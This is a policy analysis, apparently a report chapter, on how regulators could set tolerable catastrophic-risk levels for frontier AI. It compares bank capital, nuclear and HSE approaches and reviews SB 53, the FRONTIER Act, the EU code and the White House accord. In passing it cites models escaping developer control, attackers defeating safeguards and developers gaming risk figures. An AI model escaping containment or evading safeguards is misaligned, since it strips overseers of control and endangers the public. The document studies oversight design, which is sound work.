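Bank regulators faced a similar problem after the financial crisis, because the failure of a very large bank does much more damage than that of an ordinary one. The Dodd-Frank Act directed the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to set stricter standards for larger banks. After taking public comments, its board required the eight most important, known as global systemically important banks (GSIBs), to hold extra capital. It explained the calculation in *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* (2015).

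The aim is to equalise expected harm, which is a bank's probability of failure multiplied by the cost of that failure to society. Each of these banks should have the same expected harm as a reference bank, a large bank whose failure would not threaten the financial system.

Suppose the reference bank has a one-in-200 chance of failing each year, and its failure would cost society $20 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If another bank's failure would cost $100 billion, five times as much, its chance of failing must be one-fifth as large, or one in 1,000, to keep the expected harm the same.

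The Federal Reserve used the past losses of large American banks to estimate how much capital would achieve this. The formula is:

extra capital = 2.18 × ln(*R*)

Here *R* is the bank's social cost divided by the reference bank's, ln is the natural logarithm, and the result is a percentage of risk-weighted assets. A bank with five times the reference bank's social cost needs about 3.5 percent extra capital. Each additional 1.5 percentage points of capital roughly halves the chance of failure.

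The formula needs only the ratio of the two social costs. The Federal Reserve estimates this ratio from a score based on features such as a bank's size, complexity and links with other financial firms. But the method does not show that the reference bank's own risk is tolerable, so the Federal Reserve makes a value judgement when it chooses that bank. If it chose a reference bank with the same capital but half the social cost, the larger bank's surcharge would rise from 3.5 to 5 percent.

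An AI version would also need a reference danger. One candidate is HSE's limit for industrial accidents, a one-in-5,000 yearly chance of at least 50 deaths. An attack that kills a million people is 20,000 times as deadly as an accident that kills 50, so to keep expected harm the same, the limit would be a yearly chance of one in 100 million. This uses the British figure far beyond its purpose, and no developer could demonstrate that its model met such a limit.

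Banks' loss records show how much safer a given amount of capital makes a bank. Nobody has comparable evidence on how much a filter or a security team reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe, and there is no agreed measure of how much harm a model could do.

The method may still be useful for comparing models. If tests show that a new model makes each would-be attacker ten times as likely to succeed as an older one did, a regulator could require its safeguards to let through only one-tenth as many attackers. The risk would then stay about the same, whatever it was to begin with, but someone would still have to decide whether the older model was safe enough.

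### A shock the system must survive

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that elected politicians should set a standard of resilience for the financial system, clear enough for the public to monitor, and that an independent body should apply it. A safer system may mean less lending and slower growth, and unelected officials have no mandate to decide how much growth to give up. But politicians are badly placed to apply the standard from day to day, because relaxing it in a boom is popular and the damage may not appear until after the next election.

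Britain has part of this arrangement. A 2012 law created the Financial Policy Committee inside the Bank of England to find and reduce risks to the financial system as a whole. Its members are mostly central bankers and outside experts, with a Treasury representative who cannot vote. The committee must protect the system's resilience and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy. The law bars it from actions it believes would seriously damage the financial sector's ability to contribute to growth. The Treasury sends the committee recommendations at least once a year, and the committee must explain why it rejects any of them.

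However, neither Parliament nor the Treasury has specified how severe a crisis the banks must survive. The Bank of England's committees choose the stress-test scenario, which in 2025 included a 5 percent fall in British GDP and a 28 percent fall in house prices. In December 2025, the Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for the highest-quality forms of bank capital from about 14 to about 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. The committee published its reasons, and members of Parliament can question it about them, but unelected officials made a decision that Tucker would give to politicians.

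A resilience standard could suit AI because it does not require anyone to estimate how often an attack will happen. For example, a legislature could require that a model give no significant help with a biological weapon to someone with an undergraduate science degree, even if that person has defeated its main safeguard. It could also require developers to protect their models against theft by a well-funded criminal group. An independent body would design tests for these requirements and update them as attackers improved.

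The legislature would still have to choose how strong an attacker to plan for. Anthropic made such a choice by itself in May 2025, when it stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders. A standard also protects only against the dangers it covers. Lehman Brothers ran monthly stress tests that left out most of the assets that could ruin it. The independent body would therefore need the power to add scenarios the legislature had not thought of.

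### Benefits that outweigh the risk

The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte dated 22 July 2026, defines the tolerable level in words instead of a number or a scenario. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Licensed private verifiers would apply this test to the largest developers, under regulations from the Department of Commerce.

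The definition has advantages. It covers models that a company uses internally as well as those it releases. It makes verifiers consider both how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, and it accounts for the benefits lost by refusing a useful model. Congress would not have to update a number in the law each time the evidence changed.

But the test lets a developer go ahead as long as the expected harm is less than the benefits, which in the earlier hypothetical release means any chance of disaster below 1 percent. HSE, by contrast, rules out some risks whatever the benefits.

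The permitted risk also rises with the benefits. A later model with ten times the expected benefits could pass with a 9 percent chance of the same disaster. A developer could therefore meet the standard by making a model more useful without making it safer.

Verifiers would not have to consider who benefits or who bears the risk. They could count the developer's profits and its customers' gains as benefits, even if most of the possible victims would get nothing. A model could therefore pass the bill's test without the people it endangers getting the fair exchange that Hansson requires.

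The comparison is also unequal, because it counts all of a model's anticipated benefits but counts a harm only if it is a foreseeable and material risk that meets the bill's definition of catastrophic. To meet that definition, a single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model would also have to help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. If a model contributed to a hundred separate incidents with 40 deaths each, none of the 4,000 deaths would count against it.

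HSE uses almost the same threshold of 50 deaths for industrial accidents, but also sets a maximum frequency for them. Congress could set a maximum frequency too, and keep the benefit test for risks below it. It could also tell verifiers to count only benefits that society would lose by waiting for a safer version, and to report separately how the people exposed to the risk would fare.

### How much growth would justify a risk of extinction

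Weighing AI's benefits against catastrophe requires deciding how much risk to human survival a given gain in prosperity would justify. Stanford economist Charles Jones works this out with a model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In the model's simplest version, AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Society decides how many years to use AI before switching it off for good, after which incomes stop growing.

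Jones compares the value of a year of life with what a person consumes in a year. In the United States today, the ratio is about six. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as the growth rate exceeds the chance of extinction multiplied by this ratio. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, a ratio of six gives 6 percent, which is less than the growth rate, so society uses AI. As people get richer, staying alive becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. Society should stop when the ratio reaches ten, because the chance of extinction multiplied by the ratio then equals the growth rate.

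How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value.

| Effect of doubling a person's income | Years of using AI | Income at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always adds the same amount of well-being | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Adds half as much as the previous doubling | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| Adds a quarter as much as the previous doubling | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

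So changing one assumption about the value of money can raise the acceptable risk of extinction from 2 percent to 33 percent. The yearly risk matters just as much. If it were 2 percent instead of 1, the first-year cost would be 12 percent, more than the growth, so society should not use AI at all under any of the three assumptions.

People who place little value on getting richer would accept more risk from AI for longer lives than for extra income. Jones finds that if AI led to medicines that halved the death rate, even these people might accept a one-time extinction risk of roughly 25%. They would be trading a risk of death for a longer life, so the declining value of extra money matters less.

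These results are not recommendations. The model assumes that everyone is identical, gets an equal share of the gains and faces the same danger, so it cannot be used to judge whether it is fair to impose the risk on someone who gains little. It also gives no separate weight to future generations that would never exist. The results mainly show that two verifiers could apply the FRONTIER Act's test honestly and still reach very different levels of acceptable risk.

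### What the public and experts have said

A public body can also ask people what they would accept. Officials who follow the UK government's *Managing risks to the public* do this alongside their cost-benefit analysis, and take explicit steps to learn what worries people and why.

In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, polled 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

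Both polls suggest most Americans want more caution than a race between companies would produce. But the questions did not mention a probability or a specific benefit people would have to give up. Someone who wants AI "proven safe" might accept a one-in-a-million risk, or no risk at all.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed survey of experts. The researchers invited 379 people from universities, government, business and civil society, and 166 took part in autumn 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

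| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders, including governments, companies and affected people, should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

The experts clearly opposed letting companies decide alone, even temporarily, but they did not want to leave the decision entirely to governments. A legislature could satisfy many of them by consulting a broad panel and then setting the level itself, much as the NRC did with its workshops. Some participants warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. This objection applies more to asking people how likely an attack is than to asking how much risk they would accept.

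The experts agreed less on how to justify a level of risk. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all scored about 0.6. Inferring a limit from risks people already take, such as driving, scored almost zero. A strict rule against releasing any model that exceeds a risk threshold also scored almost zero, mainly because the experts did not trust current estimates of risk. They were much firmer about "red lines", meaning abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Pausing when a model crosses a red line scored 1.27.

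Schuett and colleagues also ran an online consultation that anyone could join, but only 45 people did. They acknowledge that the expert survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable, since it included no question about whether thresholds are the right tool.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), a smaller survey, did test that question. It asked 76 experts about 27 possible measures, including a clear limit on risk or capability, set by a third party, that would immediately halt development or deployment if crossed. Between 51 and 78 percent, depending on the kind of harm, agreed that this would effectively reduce the risk, and 97 percent thought it was technically feasible.

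The survey asked participants to assume that the law would require each measure and that competent regulators would oversee it, so the results are optimistic. Only about 8 percent of the participants worked in industry.

### Risks that nobody can measure

Many critics doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on an unprecedented catastrophe. The NRC's advisers likewise did not think anyone could show with much confidence that severe fuel melting in reactors was far rarer than one in 10,000 a year, because sabotage, earthquakes and simultaneous failures were so hard to predict.

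To avoid relying on a single estimate, they proposed one limit on how often the fuel could melt and another on the chance that a melted core would release a large amount of radioactive material. An AI regulator could similarly set one limit on how often attackers get past a model's safeguards and another on how much the model helps those who succeed. It could test both directly, but neither test would show how many people will attempt an attack.

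*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty in risk estimates. If a government will tolerate a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack but the estimates could be ten times too low, it should allow only models with an estimated risk below one in 100,000. The paper also recommends "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety when data are scarce.

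A margin works only if someone has a rough idea of how wrong the estimates could be. Where nobody does, a resilience standard or a red line is better than a probability. Both still imply some level of accepted risk, but a regulator can enforce them without calculating it.

### Politicians who accept more risk than voters

A government may want the jobs, tax revenue and military advantages of AI more than its voters do, and so set a looser limit than they would. Political pressure can also change an established standard, as happened recently at the NRC. In May 2025, the US president ordered changes at the agency and criticised the scientific model behind its radiation rules. The NRC's draft rule of July 2026 kept that model (Zhang, 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*) but dropped the requirement to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable".

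The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the dose limits had not changed and the agency was only removing ambiguity, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). But the proposal would raise the dose limits for radioactive discharges. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that workers and the public could receive higher doses just to save the industry money.

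The agency kept its view of the facts and changed how hard companies must work to reduce the risk. Because that duty was written down, critics could see the change and the public had 45 days to comment. Under a verbal test like the FRONTIER Act's, a government could loosen the standard less visibly, by licensing verifiers who put a higher value on the benefits.

An independent body can slow attempts to loosen the limit, but it should not be able to block them forever, since voters may decide they want more risk. A legislature could require a public vote and a written explanation before any such change. Voters would then know whom to blame, which they do not when a company rewrites its own framework.

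### One country's level and everyone else's risk

Countries often tolerate different levels of risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency leaves specific nuclear thresholds to national authorities, and Behrens and Özcan report that France's limit on the chance of reactor failure is ten times as strict as the American one. With AI, a lax limit in one country can endanger people everywhere.

Suppose five countries each have one developer. Four of them limit the yearly chance of a global catastrophe to one in 100,000, and the fifth allows one in 1,000. If the risks are independent and each developer just meets its limit, the total is about 1.04 in 1,000. Almost all of it comes from the fifth country, so further caution by the other four would hardly reduce it. If all five allowed one in 1,000, the total would be about five in 1,000, so the four stricter limits prevent almost four-fifths of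 that risk. Strict limits are therefore useful even when one country does not adopt them, but less so if customers and researchers move to that country.

A minimum standard shared across countries would help more. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union said they intended to define thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in France. They had not agreed on a set of thresholds when that summit took place in February 2025. Through the Basel Committee, countries have agreed on minimum standards for banks while keeping control of their own laws and the freedom to be stricter. A similar agreement on AI would have to include the few countries where frontier developers are based, whose governments have the most to lose from a strict limit.

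## Supervisory checks in law, proposals and voluntary agreements

As of December 2026, no American law sets a tolerable level of risk for frontier AI. State laws let each developer choose its own level and require it to publish that choice. Other checks take more of the decision away from the developer. An auditor can test whether the company follows its own framework, and a reviewer can judge whether that framework is good enough. A regulator can require stronger safeguards as a model becomes more dangerous, and an official or a judge can stop the model altogether. Outside the European Union, most of these checks exist only in bills, research papers and promises.

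### Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send it a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

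The developer sets its own risk threshold, and no outside auditor has to check it. If a company breaks the law, the state's attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company can face a penalty for ignoring the threshold it published, but not for publishing a loose one. It may also loosen its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Under a similar rule, Lehman Brothers could have raised its risk limit, but it would have had to explain why in public.

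SB 53's defenders see it as a way to collect evidence for better laws later. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) writes that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. The law lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies some means of checking what the companies disclose. How much the state learns will depend on choices it is still making, such as how detailed a framework has to be and which incident reports officials look at first. Ziosi also expects California to need more capacity to evaluate models.

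New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It gives oversight to the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks, so some of the officials should know how to question a firm about the limits it sets for itself. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has followed the same approach in its law, SB 315.

### Auditors under the White House agreement

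On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", an agreement signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. The commitments are voluntary. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will continue to let the largest developers regulate themselves.

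Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists four layers in the agreement: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the board. The first three resemble a bank's three lines of defence, and in both cases the board oversees them. The controls correspond to the first line, where the people who take a risk have to manage it. Internal monitoring corresponds to the second line, the risk management function, and the independent audits correspond to the third, internal audit.

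The White House agreement is stronger than the banking model in one respect, because the auditors come from outside the company. But the company still hires them, and the agreement has no equivalent of a bank's supervisor, so an auditor who finds a serious problem reports it to the same company that chose the level of risk. If the company does nothing, it has broken a promise that is only "morally binding".

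The companies will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and the control standards and board reviews will follow in January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Hiring the auditors before the control standards are due could be useful if they help to make the standards testable, but it could also mean that each company knows who will be checking it before it settles what they will check.

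The federal government also has an unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models, dated August 2026. Keeping the details of a weapons test secret may be sensible, since publishing them could help an attacker. Keeping the acceptable level of risk secret is much harder to justify, because the public cannot debate it as it could the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft safety goals.

### A compulsory audit in the FRONTIER Act

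The FRONTIER Act, the House bill whose benefit test the previous section described, would make audits compulsory. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The bill has not become law. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to take it up in September and, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, wanted to add wording on containing AI models (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce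 any bill still unfinished when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The text from the U.S. House of Representatives classifies companies by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous three years. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Both would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for what a framework covers.

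Each developer would still pick its own thresholds. The bill calls them "risk thresholds", but it uses them to judge whether a model has a dangerous capability, so they are closer to capability thresholds. The department could require a company to have a threshold, and perhaps to explain it, but the bill does not direct the department to set it.

An outside auditor would check once a year whether the company had substantially complied with its framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other. The company could pay for the audit, but the payment could not depend on the result. It would have to give the auditor access to its records, systems and staff, although it could forbid copying or require the auditor to read sensitive documents on company premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

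Suppose a framework allows release if a filter stops 99 percent of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and an auditor's tests confirm that it does. In the earlier example, which assumed 1,000 attempts a year, such a filter left a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. The company passes the audit because the auditor checks whether it followed its framework, not whether the public would accept that chance. Such an audit would have caught Lehman when it stopped enforcing its limit on single transactions, but not when it openly raised its overall limit.

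A company that broke its framework, missed a report or failed to arrange the audit would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per day for each violation. A violation lasting a full year could cost $365 million, less than 2 percent of the $20 billion that the hypothetical developer stood to gain from a release, so a fine alone might not stop the developer. But the attorney general could also ask a court to order the company to comply.

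The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the same areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, expects this to override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. In exchange, state attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and bring cases under the federal law.

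The bill's ban on state rules has no delayed start, but developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks and arrange their first audit. If Hashim is right about which laws the bill overrides, California could lose the power to enforce its framework rules months before the federal ones applied. Congress could prevent this by having the ban and the federal requirements take effect on the same day.

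### The European code's test for acceptable risk

The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it lets a public authority question whether a developer's standard is good enough. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties to evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

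A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the law.

The code requires a company that signs it to decide in advance when a systemic risk is acceptable. For each risk, the company normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must explain why the risk would be acceptable at each tier with the planned safeguards, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that prove weaker than expected. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead with the model until it has reduced the risk.

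This requires more precision than Stelling and colleagues found in the companies' frameworks. A company that signed the code would find it difficult to define a tier only as "significant help" to an attacker. But the code does not specify how much risk is acceptable. One company could tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mass-casualty attack each year while another tolerated only 1 in 100,000, and each could write measurable tiers to match.

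The developer makes the first judgement, usually with help from outside evaluators. It then sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

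The Commission could use these powers to set a common limit on risk without announcing it. If it rejected every framework that tolerated more than a certain risk, developers would soon work out where the limit was. That would be quicker than passing a law, but officials would be making the value judgement case by case, largely out of public view, and Tucker would want elected politicians to make it.

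The Act is weakest on AI that developers use internally. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that some duties apply during development, but that tools a company builds only for its own use remain largely outside any formal regime. Yet developers often use their most capable models internally before anyone outside the company has access to them.

### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would add a second outside check for very large developers, which would have to hire an independent verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. Unlike the annual auditor, the verifier would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, using the bill's benefit test.

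To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods. The department could revoke the licence if the verifier did not follow the plan or if its methods became obsolete. It could also revoke the licence if a model the verifier had passed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act.

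The verifier would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risk required it. It would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it.

| Days after the developer receives a report | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 | The developer tells the verifier how it has responded or will respond to the recommendations |
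| 21 | The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough |
| 30 | The developer sends the department its own report with the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report |

If new evidence overturned an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to submit an extra report, and the developer would then have seven days to reply. The department could also order an assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

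Suppose the verifier recommends a stricter filter, the developer replies that it will keep the old one, and the verifier calls that inadequate in its signed opinion on day 21. The developer has met its deadlines. The bill's penalties for very large developers cover failures such as not hiring a verifier, refusing access, not replying or misleading the department, but they do not expressly cover rejecting the verifier's advice. If the verifier thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary can then stop the model. If the danger is serious but not imminent, the bill leaves the department to decide in future rules when a company has to act.

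Most of the risks the verifier finds will probably fall into this gap. A bank supervisor who thinks a bank's controls are weak can act before the bank is about to fail. Congress could close the gap by letting the department order any correction the verifier has recommended, with a right of appeal for the developer.

The developer would choose its own verifier, and competition could tempt verifiers to be lenient. The licence is meant to counter this. Lawsuits would do little to discourage leniency, because the bill protects a licensed verifier from almost all claims over a catastrophe. Victims or their families could sue only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove to a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. The protection may persuade more organisations to apply for licences, since no verifier could afford to pay for a catastrophe, but it also leaves a careless verifier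 with little to lose except its licence.

The new system would also have started slowly. If the bill had become law on 31 December 2026, the department would have had until the end of June 2027 to write the rules. Even if it had licensed the first verifier that day, very large developers would have had another year to hire one. The first report might not have arrived until the end of 2028, by which time developers would have released many new models.

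### Models below the coverage line

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Computing power is a convenient measure because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and because larger training runs have usually produced more capable models.

The compute threshold already misses important models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan's figures may not match the laws' count, which includes later fine-tuning, so some of these models could still exceed the threshold. But if most were under it, much of what the public would call frontier AI falls outside the laws' definition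 of a frontier model.

The FRONTIER Act would still cover Anthropic, since one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But the duty to have a framework, the verifier's assessments and the emergency powers apply to its frontier models. The secretary could generally not use the bill to stop one of Anthropic's smaller models, even if it turned out to be more dangerous. The main exception would be a model derived from a larger one that the secretary had already stopped.

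The problem will grow as developers become more efficient. If the number of operations needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. The bill requires the department to take such advances into account when it reviews the threshold every two years. But the department may only raise the threshold, and greater efficiency is a reason to lower it.

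The European threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing if its abilities justify this. The lower threshold should cover many of the models Kaplan described, though at threefold gains it too would be out of date within a few years. The bill would do better to keep the computing threshold as an easy first test and add any model that shows dangerous abilities on a stated test. The department would have to keep those tests current. For the largest companies, the bill could cover every new general-purpose model, since it already identifies those companies by revenue and spending.

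### Safety buffers modelled on bank capital

Banks must hold more capital when their assets are riskier, and Mehta proposes a similar rule for the models that developers use internally. Models that could do more damage would need stronger safeguards and more outside testing. A government body would collect figures from all developers and adjust the requirements.

The main measure is effective compute-at-risk, which stands for how far the harm would spread if the model misbehaved:

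compute-at-risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computing power used to train the model. *A* is its autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. *R* is its reach, also from 0 to 1, which depends on how many people and other systems the model could affect.

In Mehta's worked example, a developer uses a model internally as a research agent. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The best estimates are 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, and multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. The regulator uses these upper estimates and gets about 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so the incomplete disclosure moves the model into that tier.

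Two other measures can add to the requirements. One counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with deeper access. The other scores from 0 to 1 how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

| Measure | Example model | Standard for the strictest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted hours of testing | 588 | At least 1,000 |
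| Consistency of safe behaviour | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The developer's own staff did 1,200 hours of testing, but these count for only 360 because the staff are not independent. A national AI safety institute did 80 hours with limited access, which count for 32. The developer needs another 412 weighted hours to reach 1,000. That would take its own staff almost 1,400 hours but fully independent testers with full access only 412, so the formula gives the company a reason to open its systems to outside testers.

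Until the developer meets the standards, it has to restrict the model's network access and stop the model from writing to software that other systems use, and it cannot give the model to more people. An independent evaluation also has to take place. The requirements would tighten across the industry when capabilities were rising quickly, just as banks may have to hold extra capital during a credit boom.

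Bank capital pays for losses after they happen, but a buffer such as a thousand hours of testing covers none of the damage if the model causes a disaster. Mehta acknowledges other limits of the comparison. Auditors can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but developers have no equivalent accounts of a model's capabilities. There is also no market price that reflects how risky a model is. AI changes faster than credit markets, and no central bank can step in after a misaligned system has spread.

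Developers would have an incentive to game the figures, as banks did with their risk models. Mehta wants standard tables for autonomy and reach, and audits with penalties for misreporting. Mehta also wants each company to publish its own score beside the standard one, which would help outsiders notice if the company's estimates were always lower.

Honest reporting would not fix the formula's other weaknesses. Because it depends on training compute, it can miss capable models trained with less compute, as the 10²⁶ line does. If a more efficient developer built an equally capable model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the upper estimate would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵, far below the strictest tier, unless the regulator adjusted the figure for efficiency. Because the formula multiplies its factors, a dangerous model that is completely isolated would also score zero, even though someone could still steal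 it. Mehta would set a minimum reach for very capable models to prevent this.

The scale for autonomy and reach moves with the industry, which Mehta counts as an advantage. But if a rival built a system twice as autonomous as today's leader, the example model's upper autonomy estimate would fall from 0.85 to about 0.43, and its score would drop to roughly 3.2 × 10²⁵. The model would leave the strictest tier without having changed. This is the same moving-baseline problem that marginal risk has, and a fixed scale would avoid it.

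The cut-offs in the example are all illustrative, and a trial would have to replace them with tested ones. The trial could show how quickly a developer responds to a warning, or whether two evaluators give the same model the same score, but somebody would still have to decide how much danger people should have to accept in the strictest tier. No American agency has the authority to require these buffers, and the proposal would begin as a voluntary scheme.

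### Who could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could start with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem, but without notice if there was no time. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide.

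A provisional order would last at most 45 days. If the developer asked for a hearing on the tenth day and the secretary took the full 30 days, five days would remain to issue a final order. The final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with fresh findings. A developer could challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

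A verifier would weigh a model's risks against its benefits, but the secretary could issue these orders without considering the benefits. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of the listed disasters. Read literally, these definitions cover a model that carries such a risk today, even if the disaster might be years away. A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly. Congress should settle the question, because the literal reading would give one political appointee power over almost any model with serious dangers.

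In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would make models much harder to stop. The department would have to persuade a federal court that a risk was foreseeable and imminent, and that it met the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

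| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may assess a developer? | Verifiers with a licence from the Department of Commerce | Evaluators that register and certify themselves |
| Who may set standards for assessments? | The department | Only Congress, through a new law |
| Who may stop a model? | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the department asks |
| How much weight does a court give the department's view? | It overturns an order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | It decides every question for itself |

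Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects that, without licences, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft tells the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but does not mention the harm from failing to block it. A judge could presumably consider both, but the instruction would favour the developer.

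Anthropic has a reasonable concern about political abuse. An official could invent a safety emergency to punish a company that had criticised the government, and 45 days would be enough to do real damage. Requiring a judge's approval protects against that. Judges already approve urgent orders in other fields within hours, so Congress could require early court review and model it on existing practice. It could also tell the judge to give the danger to the public the same weight as the developer's losses.

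The draft is better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim, otherwise very critical, praises its provisions on company security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. After the leak, Anthropic said the part that would override state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

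### What the heads of the companies have proposed

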